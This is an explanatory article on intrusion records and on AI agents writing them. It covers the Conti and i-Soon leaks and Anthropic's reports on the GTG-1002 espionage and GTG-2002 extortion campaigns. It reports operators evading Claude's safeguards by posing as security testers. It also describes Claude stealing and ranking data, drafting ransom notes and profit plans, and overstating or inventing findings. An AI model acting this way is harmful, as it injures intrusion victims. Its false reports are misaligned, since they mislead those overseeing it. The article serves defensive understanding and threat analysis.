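# Attack documentation and operational reports written by AI models for criminal and state operators

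## What records an intruder keeps, and how a language model comes to write them

Attack documentation is the written record of a computer intrusion. It covers the plan, the systems found, the stolen passwords and files, and the steps the intruders took. An operational report draws on that record to tell an operator, a colleague or a manager how the intrusion is going or what to do next. People used to write both themselves. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have described intrusions in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, did much of the writing. Some of the threat actors (the security industry's term for people or groups who carry out malicious activity) were criminals, and others worked for governments. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that report on misuse of their own products or sell security services.

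AI played a limited part in most break-ins in 2025. Summarizing that year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became a direct result of AI.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion starts with the choice of a target. A contractor that spies for a government gets its targets from the client. A ransomware group, which encrypts a victim's files and sells the victim the key, looks for organisations that can pay. The intruder then gathers information about the target's systems and people, a step called reconnaissance. By this point the intruder already has some records, usually a target list, research notes and a rough plan.

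The intruders then break in. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, they most often did this by exploiting a software flaw (32% of intrusions). In another 11%, they phoned someone and persuaded them to give access. In 10%, they used a foothold from an earlier compromise, which was the most common route in ransomware cases, at 30%.

The first machine intruders compromise rarely holds what they came for, so they move to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement. At this stage they quickly accumulate notes on which machines exist, which accounts give access to each, and what they have already tried. When they copy data out of the network, known as exfiltration, they also list what they took and where they put it. A criminal group then extorts the victim by making a demand, negotiating and threatening to publish the data, while a spy sorts the material and delivers it to whoever ordered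 it.

Intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection across Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and 122 days in its espionage cases. Nobody can keep track of a large network from memory over four months and several people's shifts.

### Five kinds of document

The paperwork falls into five kinds, which differ mainly in who needs them.

| Kind | Typical contents | Main readers |
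|---|---|---|
| Plans | Targets, goals, order of steps, who does what | Team leaders and the operators who carry out the plan |
| Technical findings | Weaknesses, working passwords, how systems connect, what failed | Operators inside the network, and whoever takes over from them |
| Inventories | Systems under control; stolen data by type, size and date | Operators, people who sort the data, negotiators, sales staff |
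| Summaries for decision-makers | State of the operation, value of the data, the victim's ability to pay | Managers, clients, negotiators |
| Code and its specifications | Programs, and descriptions of what they must do | Programmers and testers |

A training manual is a plan written for reuse. A ransom note is written for the victim, so it fits none of the five kinds of record, but its facts come from the inventories and summaries. A penetration test, which is an authorised attack that ends in a report to the system's owner, produces much the same set of records, so none of the five kinds is unique to crime.

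### The Conti leaks

Most of what outsiders know about such records inside a criminal group comes from two leaks at Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware operation. In August 2021 a low-ranking member unhappy with his pay posted the group's manuals on a criminal forum. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021) reported that Conti had used them to train affiliates, the partners who break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. In February 2022, days after Conti declared its support for the Russian government, someone published its internal chats.

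In *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) count 168,740 Conti chat messages between 450 user IDs from June 2020 to March 2022, with a gap of about ten weeks in the first winter. The chats appear genuine. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) found the Bitcoin addresses in the chats consistent with known Conti payments, and they cite other researchers who matched gaps in the logs to police action against the group.

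Conti needed manuals because it kept losing people. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for repetitive work, and turnover among the lower ranks was high, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022). *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), by the threat-intelligence firm KELA, describes a chat channel that held 16 written procedures, covering the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Linguists at Talos, Cisco's security research group, translated the 2021 manuals in full and concluded that a newcomer with relatively little experience could use them to compromise a major corporate network. They based this on reading the manuals, and Talos did not test it with a novice. The linguists also noticed many grammatical mistakes, a sign of hurried writing, and at least one instruction was more laborious than what Talos's responders usually saw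 in real attacks. Still, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, good documentation had already lowered the skill that an attack required.

The specialists also used documents to pass information to one another. In KELA's reconstruction, hacking teams broke in, stole data and encrypted the network. A research team then studied the victim and the stolen files, and prepared reports for callers, who telephoned the company's employees and managers to blackmail them. Researchers and negotiators looked up the company's revenue and usually set the ransom at 1 to 3% of it. Some victims who paid also received a report on how Conti had broken in.

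Programmers worked from even narrower descriptions, which can limit how much each person knows about the crime. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) reports that Conti's leader, known as Stern, explained that a coder might build a single module without understanding the whole project. One developer of the group's malware apparently believed he was working on an advertising-analytics system.

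Staff also used the chats to request salaries and expenses. Gray and colleagues traced 419 Bitcoin addresses for salaries, worth $21.9 million, and 227 for reimbursements. In one message, a manager called Mango listed for Stern the five groups in his part of the organisation, with a headcount and budget for each. The budgets totalled $146,294 a month.

Poor records cost Conti money. Staff lost control of infected machines because someone had forgotten to renew a domain or pay for a server, and KrebsOnSecurity judged the group to be "in serious need of some workflow management and tracking tools". One negotiator also complained that he could not find files a victim had asked for, because the directory listing shown to the victim included files the hacking team had not downloaded.

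Middle managers at Conti regularly demanded reports, but Check Point Research found most of these missing from the leaked chats, because staff sent them through encrypted messages or private note-sharing services. The leak therefore documents requests for reports much better than the reports themselves.

### The i-Soon files

The nearest equivalent for state espionage is a leak from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese government agencies. On 16 February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 of its files, images and chat messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, written within days, treated their authenticity as undecided. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, later relied on them for a four-part study, *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese officials.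 The charges are allegations, and the defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced them.

In the process that BfV describes, i-Soon's paperwork begins with the client, whose wishes determine the targets and goals. i-Soon then researches the target's defences and drafts a preliminary plan before it assembles a team and chooses or builds the tools. In its own presentation, the company claimed to have more than 70 people in a research team, three penetration teams and a support team. The research team probably did the reconnaissance and passed its results to the penetration teams.

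i-Soon tracked its progress in a running table with ten columns and one row per target. According to BfV, the columns included the target's name and country, the type of data, the size and date of the sample taken, the access i-Soon held, and comments. The table served as an inventory, a status report and a sales catalogue. Chat logs show that i-Soon sent samples to customers for evaluation. If the customer approved, i-Soon delivered the complete data set, and if not, it went to get other data. The sample from one Kazakh telecommunications company was 820 gigabytes.

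SentinelOne noted that another document matched targets with the fees they had earned, including $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* puts the price of a hacked email inbox at roughly $10,000 to $75,000 and the number of client bureaus at 43 or more. With that many customers, mix-ups were likely. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes an exchange in which an employee told his boss that they had just hacked a university on the latest list, and learned that the client had never asked for it.

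Like Conti, i-Soon taught from written material, but openly and on a larger scale. Its training college took more than 3,000 students a year, some from state institutions. BfV found offline self-study material in the teaching programme.

Both organisations also relied on one team handing an operation, or access to a victim's network, to another. The description of the access could set its price. According to KELA's account of one negotiation, a broker who supplied Conti wanted 35% of the ransom for administrator access to a network and 15% for an ordinary user's account. But some handoffs now happen too quickly for anyone to read anything. The median time Mandiant reported between the first break-in and the transfer to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection.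 Kutscher describes this as a change in how criminals cooperate and does not attribute it to AI. Written handoff notes matter most when a person or a model has to take over an unfinished job.

### Why an agent keeps files

A chatbot that answers a question leaves little behind except the answer. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses software tools over many steps. The software around it, called scaffolding, gives it the tools, splits up the work and carries results from one step to the next.

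Such a system writes things down because of two limits in the model. The first is the context window, the amount of text the model can attend to at once. Everything the agent reads takes up room there, including the output of each command it runs. The software engineer Osmani explains in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that performance declines well before it is full. The second limit is that a model by default carries nothing over from one session to the next. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as saying that agents therefore need some way to bridge the gap between sessions.

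Language models usually carry information from one session to the next in saved files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for software developers, describes a folder that Claude checks before it starts a task and updates as it works, because it could be interrupted at any moment. In a long programming project, Claude sets up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. It reads them at the start of every later session and records what it finished and what remains at the end. In customer-service work, the same folder can hold refund policies and guidelines. Anthropic's engineers have also had one agent break a product description into a task list for another, which built the features one at a time and left structured notes for its next session.

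A model's need for notes changes over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers programmed the scaffolding to reset the context. The engineers warn that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve. A model with a larger context window could work longer before needing notes, but it would still need them for a job that runs for weeks or that a person must be able to take over.

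When the project is an intrusion, the same habit produces a persistent campaign record, a set of files that lets a model or a person resume the operation where it stopped. This takes no special criminal technique, since a progress log for a break-in can have the same structure as one for a website. The files are kept on storage that the user controls, but their text passes through the model whenever it writes or reads them.

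A log of this kind can also be wrong. Anthropic advises developers to let an agent mark a feature complete only after testing it end to end, so that the log stays trustworthy. If an agent records a password as working without trying it, the error carries over into every later session.

### Advising, drafting and self-recording

"The AI wrote the attack documents" can describe quite different arrangements. In the simplest, the model only gives advice. A person asks how something works, reads the answer, then acts on it and keeps their own notes, if any. The model serves the same purpose as Conti's manuals, except that the reader can ask it follow-up questions.

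A model that drafts on request works from what the person gives it, such as rough notes or a list of stolen files to turn into a briefing for a manager. Conti's research team wrote briefings of this kind. A model used this way cannot see the victim's network, so it cannot check the notes against it, and it may add its own mistakes.

With self-recording, the agent carries out the steps and records them as it goes. For example, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion methods, Claude generated documentation throughout a 2025 espionage campaign by the group Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002, including records of harvested credentials. The operator may not have watched any of the steps and may learn of them only from the file. That makes errors harder to catch than in a report the model drafts from facts a person supplied.

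Any estimate of uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it, also depends on whether the model drafted a report for the operator or recorded its own work. A drafted report saves someone an afternoon of writing. A self-recorded log saves the writing too, but it is mostly a by-product of work that the agent did in the operator's place, and its page count measures neither the writing saved nor the work done. An investigator who finds polished reports on a criminal's server may also need the session logs to tell which kind they are.

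## The 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude kept the records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it traced the activity to an espionage campaign, banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. Anthropic labelled the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

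The group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four, and Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers did not successfully breach the US government.

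Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. It is unclear what the percentage measures. The November report puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", but Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted tasks in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). A count of tasks can understate the human part, since a decision to break into a ministry and a routine scan each count as one.

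People also built the framework that ran the campaign. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. The framework then split the attack into tasks for several copies of Claude, tracked the progress of each attack and combined the results from many sessions. Most of the hacking tools it connected to Claude were ordinary open-source ones. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by passing the work off as legitimate security testing.

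### The documents, phase by phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Claude produced written output in all but the first, and people used most of that output to make decisions.

| Phase | What Claude wrote | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | A catalogue of systems and possible weaknesses, with a summary | Whether to go further |
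| 3. Finding weaknesses | A report on what Claude could exploit, with recommendations | Whether to break in |
| 4. Stolen credentials and lateral movement | A map of which credentials opened which systems | Whether to use them, above all on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Stolen material sorted by intelligence value, with a summary | What to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Structured files on the whole campaign | What to do next |

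During reconnaissance, Claude worked on several targets at once and kept a separate context for each. For some targets, it catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints, the points where a network accepts connections. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of everything it had found on a target and waited for a person to review the list before starting the next step.

In the third phase, Claude looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and reported its findings to the operator, who then approved the break-in or withheld approval. The report also contained recommendations, so the operator read a case for going ahead written by the same model that had done the work.

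Once an operator agreed, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network and worked out what each one opened. A person arriving later needs this kind of record most, since passwords are of little use without a note of where they work.

In the fifth phase, Claude did the kind of work that Conti gave to its research team. At one technology company, it searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Anthropic does not say how Claude judged that value, or whether the operators had told it what their client wanted. A summary report then went to a person, who approved the final list of data to take.

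Claude kept plain-text files with simple formatting throughout the campaign, not only in the sixth phase, which is called documentation and handoff. The files recorded the systems discovered, the credentials and data stolen, the techniques used and the progress of the attack. They combined the kinds of technical findings and inventories that Conti and i-Soon staff had kept by hand.

### Handoff, resumption and next steps

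Anthropic says these files let one operator take over from another, let a campaign resume after an interruption, and supported decisions about what to do next.

Claude used the files to keep track of operations across sessions that spanned several days, so nobody had to reconstruct by hand what it had already done. Anthropic was best placed to observe this use because it could see Claude read the files back in, but could not see a person open them on their own computer.

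Operators read summaries before they approved any next steps. In a shorter post with the same title as its report, Anthropic added that the files of stolen credentials and analysed systems would also help the framework plan the next stage. An error in those files could therefore affect the plan before anyone had read them.

Anthropic stated as fact that the documentation enabled a smooth handoff between operators. It wrote more cautiously that "evidence suggests" the group gave additional teams persistent access, a lasting way back into the victims' networks, after the first intrusions had collected the intelligence they were after. It did not describe that evidence, identify the victims or give the number of teams. It also did not say whether the teams received the files along with the access. A second team could have received only a working login, and Anthropic would not have seen that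 team's work if it did not use Claude. The handoff remains an inference, though a plausible one, given that i-Soon also divided its operations between teams.

### Minutes of review for hours of work

In the first of two timed examples in Anthropic's report, Claude scanned a target, found a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, broke in and explored the internal network. This took one to four hours. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the break-in.

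In the second example, Claude used stolen credentials to log in to a database, worked out its structure, extracted account details, created an account so the intruders could return, and downloaded the results. It then sorted the data and wrote a summary. Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
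|---|---|---|---|
| From first scan to internal network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | About 3–4% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | About 4–5% |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's ranges, assuming that the shortest job got the shortest review and the longest job got the longest. If each four-hour job needed ten minutes of review, one person could in principle approve the work on 24 jobs at once, which helps explain how few people a campaign against 30 organisations might need.

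The summaries made such short reviews possible because an operator who read only Claude's output could skip most of the raw scan results and database tables. Anthropic noted that Claude took in far more data than it put out as text, and treated this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material rather than mainly writing explanations for people to read.

The timings do not show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Klein thought it would have needed a team of about ten. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a similar figure, the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and called it a preliminary estimate. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at it. The estimate also covers the whole operation, including the break-ins and the searches, so the written summaries account for only an unknown part of the time saved.

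The humans must have done more than give approvals. Anthropic reported perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. If each took between 2 and 20 minutes, as in the two examples, an operator would have spent between eight minutes and two hours on approvals per campaign. Yet Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20% of total effort, several times the share in either example. The rest of the human effort presumably went into choosing targets, keeping the framework running and checking whether Claude's reports were true.

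### Overstated and invented findings

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude also reported getting into an internal system when it had not.

Anthropic has not published an error rate, and its descriptions of how often the errors occurred differ. It wrote in its post that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials, while Graham testified that the models "frequently" made up false information, citing false credentials as an example. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, cited a Stanford study of an autonomous penetration-testing agent, which offers a rough comparison. The agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants on a live network,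 but only 82% of the weaknesses it reported were valid. It was a different system, so GTG-1002's error rate may have been higher or lower.

The harm a false entry does to an operation depends on how soon it is tested. Anthropic did not trace any single error through the campaign, but the likely effects can be inferred from how the files were used. An invented password fails the first time a later session tries it, which wastes some effort and leaves a failed login that the victim's security staff may notice. The operator may also see in the file that the password worked the day before and wrongly conclude that the victim has discovered the intrusion and changed it.

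A false report of success is worse, because no one has a reason to check it. If the file records that Claude has entered a system, Claude treats that step as finished in the next session and plans from there. The operators may go on believing they have access they never gained.

Mistakes about the value of data can go unnoticed the longest. A failed login exposes a bad credential, but someone who knows the subject has to read a public document to discover that Claude wrongly ranked it as valuable intelligence. By then the operators may have used the ranking to choose what to steal and left better material behind. i-Soon's customers could catch this sort of mistake by examining a sample before they accepted the full data set.

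Errors also accumulate when a plan draws on several entries. If each finding has an 82% chance of being correct, as in the Stanford test, and errors are independent, the chance that all three findings in a plan are correct is about 55%.

Some of Claude's claims were tested technically. The framework tested suspected weaknesses by looking for a response from the target, and Claude tried stolen credentials on the systems it found. Some reports were still false, so either the tests missed some claims or Claude misreported the results.

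That left the operators to do the checking. Graham testified that they had to spend more time carefully validating all claimed results, which made the operation less effective. The checks Klein described were less rigorous. He said that at a few points the human would tell Claude to continue or stop, or say that something looked wrong and ask whether it was sure. Asking the model again is a weak test because both answers come from the same source. Opening the stolen file or trying the password is a better test, but it is hard to do for a long list of findings in two to ten minutes. Anthropic does not say whether its timed reviews included this work. If they didn't, the summaries saved less time than the examples suggest.

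Most of the attacks failed, but Anthropic has not broken down the failures by cause, so it is unclear how many resulted from the false findings. SC Media calculated that a handful of successes among 30 targets came to roughly 10 to 17%, and pointed out that this could reflect good defences as easily as the limits of the AI.

In November 2025 Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some operators have since automated part of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group whose workflow re-tested its agents' findings for working access before adding them to a running report. This retest catches a bad password or a false claim of entry, but not a document that the model has overvalued.

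### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Many security researchers reacted badly to the November report. Their most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an intrusion, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable, so the report gave defenders nothing to act on.

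In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive-security specialist who goes by djnn objected that outsiders could verify very little of Anthropic's paper. Anthropic had not named the tools or said what information the intruders took. The Stack contrasted this with the security firm Volexity, which had included indicators in its report a month earlier on another suspected Chinese group that used language models. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

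Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This may have helped those organisations, but nobody else could check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups. The report has none for GTG-1002 because it covers activity disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

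There was similarly little evidence of Chinese sponsorship at first. SC Media observed that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding. China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

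Klein and Graham have since cited overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, targets that matched Chinese intelligence interests, and the operators' working hours. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, broke for lunch, and took weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Working hours are easy to fake and prove little by themselves. The infrastructure overlaps are stronger evidence, but Anthropic has kept most of that evidence private.

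Some experts found the choice of tool odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would more likely build its own system than use a closely monitored American one, and suggested that these operators wanted to be seen. Graham said they used Claude because it was the better technology, and he credited its lead to US limits on the computing power available to China. He was asking Congress to keep restricting chip exports at the time, so this explanation suited his case.

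Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models itself. The commercial interests on both sides explain why so many people wanted evidence they could examine, but they don't settle whether the report was accurate.

The sharpest disagreement was over autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated the remark. Researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "marketing guff", though he also thought AI was a great boost.

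Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. Anthropic's post originally described thousands of requests per second, but the next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

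Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. Scanners and scripts have automated reconnaissance for years, so a high share of automated work does not by itself show what the model contributed.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 attack techniques in GTG-1002's activity. Dozens of medium-risk users in their data had tried about as many with Claude, but they gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score. In their view, the group stood out because Claude linked the techniques together inside live networks, chose what to probe next without waiting for the operator, and adapted to unexpected systems. This is a plausible account of what the model added, since an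 ordinary script does only what its author planned for. Like Beaumont, they considered the techniques themselves ordinary.

The same analysis differs slightly from the 2025 report on which steps Claude carried out and which a human directed. Guru and colleagues wrote that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary records, but that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. In the 2025 report's database example, Claude downloaded the results autonomously, before the human approval. The two accounts may describe different victims, or the download in the 2025 example may have gone to an intermediate machine. Anthropic has not explained the difference. If the later account holds for the whole campaign, the operators kept more control over the theft itself than the first report implied.

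General doubts that agents can do this kind of work are now harder to sustain. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, kept persistent campaign records of its targets, stolen credentials and standing instructions. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

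Those cases show that GTG-1002's methods were workable, but they cannot confirm the figure of 80 to 90%. MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry on the campaign. It lists the documentation as a separate technique and describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus". The entry appears to be based on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Easterly had also asked where the model hallucinated and how reliable its output was. Anthropic has given examples of the errors but has not said how many entries in GTG-1002's files were false.

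## The 2025 extortion campaign: from stolen files to ransom notes

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic labels the operation GTG-2002. Its targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

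The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files and did not encrypt anything. Encryption disrupts a hospital whatever its files contain, but a threat to publish works only if the files hold something the victim wants to keep private. Someone therefore has to read the files, and Claude did so in this operation.

The size of the campaign is uncertain. The report says it "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within a month, while Anthropic (2025), in a shorter summary, wrote that the criminal "targeted" them. Neither says how many organisations lost data or received a demand. Accounts of the timing also vary. Anthropic later dated its findings to June 2025, The Hacker News dated the operation to July, and Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* reported that it lasted more than three months.

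### From stolen records to a demand

Claude first extracted thousands of individual records from the stolen data, including social security numbers, bank details and medical files. The files from one victim, a defence contractor, included documents under US arms-export controls. Claude sorted the material by how the criminal could make money from it, whereas for GTG-1002 it had sorted by intelligence value.

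Claude then wrote three kinds of document about the victims.

| Document | Reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis after the break-in | The extortionist | To show what the intruder controlled and how much pressure that allowed |
| Profit plan | The extortionist | To compare ways of making money from one victim |
| Ransom note | The victim's executives | To persuade them to pay |

Anthropic published an example of each, but these are simulations its staff wrote after studying files from the real operation. The examples are good evidence of what the real documents were for, but weak evidence of their exact contents.

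Under the profit plans, the criminal could make money from the same theft by blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or demanding money from the individuals named in the files. Anthropic's simulated plan concerns an organisation that lives on donations, and it lists the larger donors as possible separate victims. With a plan like this, the extortionist still has something to sell if a victim refuses to pay. The simulated plan also gives a chance of success and a revenue forecast for some of the options. If the real plans included such figures, they were probably guesses, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude knew how often such demands succeed.

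Claude also read the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. By Conti's usual rule of 1 to 3% of revenue, demands of $75,000 to $500,000 would correspond to annual revenues of $2.5 million to $50 million. Anthropic has not published the victims' sizes or explained how Claude chose the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed a similar rule. Internal accounts are a better guide than public revenue in that they show how much cash the victim has.

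Claude used the same material in the ransom notes. It cited exact financial figures and staff numbers, which showed that the intruder had read the files, and tailored the threats to the regulations of the victim's industry. Victims had two or three days to respond. Some notes appeared on victims' screens when their computers started.

### Documents for the extortionist and for the victim

In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators relied on Claude's records themselves and wanted them to be true. GTG-2002's documents went to the extortionist and the victims, who had opposing interests. The extortionist needed an accurate account of what had been stolen to decide how hard to press the victim, but the ransom note only had to be convincing, so exaggeration could help.

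But the victim's executives can compare the figures in a note with their own books and ask for sample files, and a wrong figure may convince them that the intruder is bluffing. The August report doesn't mention errors in GTG-2002's documents, but there were probably some, given how often Claude overstated its findings for GTG-1002 a few months later.

Language may have been another reason to have Claude write for both sides. The victims were spread across several countries, and Anthropic's simulated version of the operator's standing instructions includes a request to reply in Russian. If that request comes from the real file, Claude was also translating, since it read the victims' records in one language and reported on them in another.

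Several other cases in the August report involve text written to deceive its reader. North Korean operatives who took remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities used Claude for their CVs, cover letters and interview answers. Once hired, they used it for programming and everyday messages to colleagues. Anthropic judged that about 80% of their use was consistent with having a job. A Telegram chatbot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered help with romance scams and advertised Claude as its model for emotionally intelligent replies.

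In two more cases, Claude produced documents for the attackers' own use. A member of a Russian-language hacking forum used it to turn browsing records stolen by malware into profiles that ranked each victim's interests, which helped in choosing whom to attack next. A Chinese group that spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases used Claude to analyse its reconnaissance and plan lateral movement. This use was closer to GTG-1002's record-keeping.

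### What reading stolen data is worth

Researchers had predicted extortion of this kind a few months earlier. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, started from a simple formula for a criminal's profit:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Attackers have usually had to choose between studying one rich target closely and treating thousands of victims alike, as most ransomware does. Reading each victim's files by hand would raise the profit per victim, but it takes too many hours to do for more than a few. Carlini and colleagues argued that a language model removes this limit because it can read the files at low cost.

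They tested the idea on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. Without any hint about what to look for, the model correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker. It had to combine clues from many messages, which a keyword search cannot do. The emails have been public for two decades, so the model may have seen discussion of them in training, which may have made the task easier than it would be with newly stolen emails.

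Processing the whole collection this way cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee. Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely, but they were thinking mainly of attacks on ordinary people's computers. Cost is much less of an obstacle when the victim is an organisation and the smallest ransom demand is $75,000.

The return also depends on how many secrets the data contains. When the same researchers had a model search a million random images from the web, it flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At their estimate of one cent per image, that search would cost about $10,000. A hospital's file server contains far more secrets per file than a random sample of the web.

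Prices on the criminal market also suggest that analysis is valuable. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* describes Anubis, a group that began advertising to affiliates in February 2025. Affiliates who used its encryption software kept 80% of the ransom. Those who brought stolen data kept 60%, and Anubis wrote a detailed article about the data, showed it to the victim and threatened to publish it. Those who brought a victim they had already broken into kept 50% and received an analysis to use in negotiations. Anubis therefore took 20% for supplying malware and 40 or 50% for services built on reading the data. The larger cuts also paid for other pressure, such as threats to alert customers and data-protection regulators, so they overstate the price of the analysis alone.

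A second group, DragonForce, launched a separate data analysis service in the same month that Anthropic published its report. According to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* (2025), DragonForce charged up to 23% of the ransom for call scripts, draft letters to management and reports that resembled legal advice. It marketed the service to affiliates whose targets had revenue of at least $15 million. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* adds that the service helped affiliates identify high-value files. GTG-2002's operator got similar documents from Claude without giving anyone a share of any ransom. None of these security firms says that Anubis or DragonForce used AI to produce theirs.

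The August report also describes GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built a working version without Claude. GTG-2002's lowest ransom demand was more than 60 times the price of the most expensive package. These are asking prices, and Anthropic did not report what either criminal earned. Malware also mattered to GTG-2002, since Claude wrote and disguised some of the tools used in the break-ins. Those tools gave the criminal access to the data but did not affect how much a victim would pay.

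### Why many victims still refuse

Payment figures give reason to doubt that better-informed threats earn much more money. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, found that only 19% of victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware*. The median payment across all cases was $140,000. If all 17 of GTG-2002's targets received a demand and behaved like Coveware's clients, about three would have paid, for a total of roughly $420,000. This estimate is rough because Coveware's clients are organisations that hired professional help.

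By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to a record low of 15%, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Encryption still seems to give criminals more leverage. In the first quarter of 2026, Coveware found that groups focused on encryption were involved in a disproportionate share of the cases that ended in payment.

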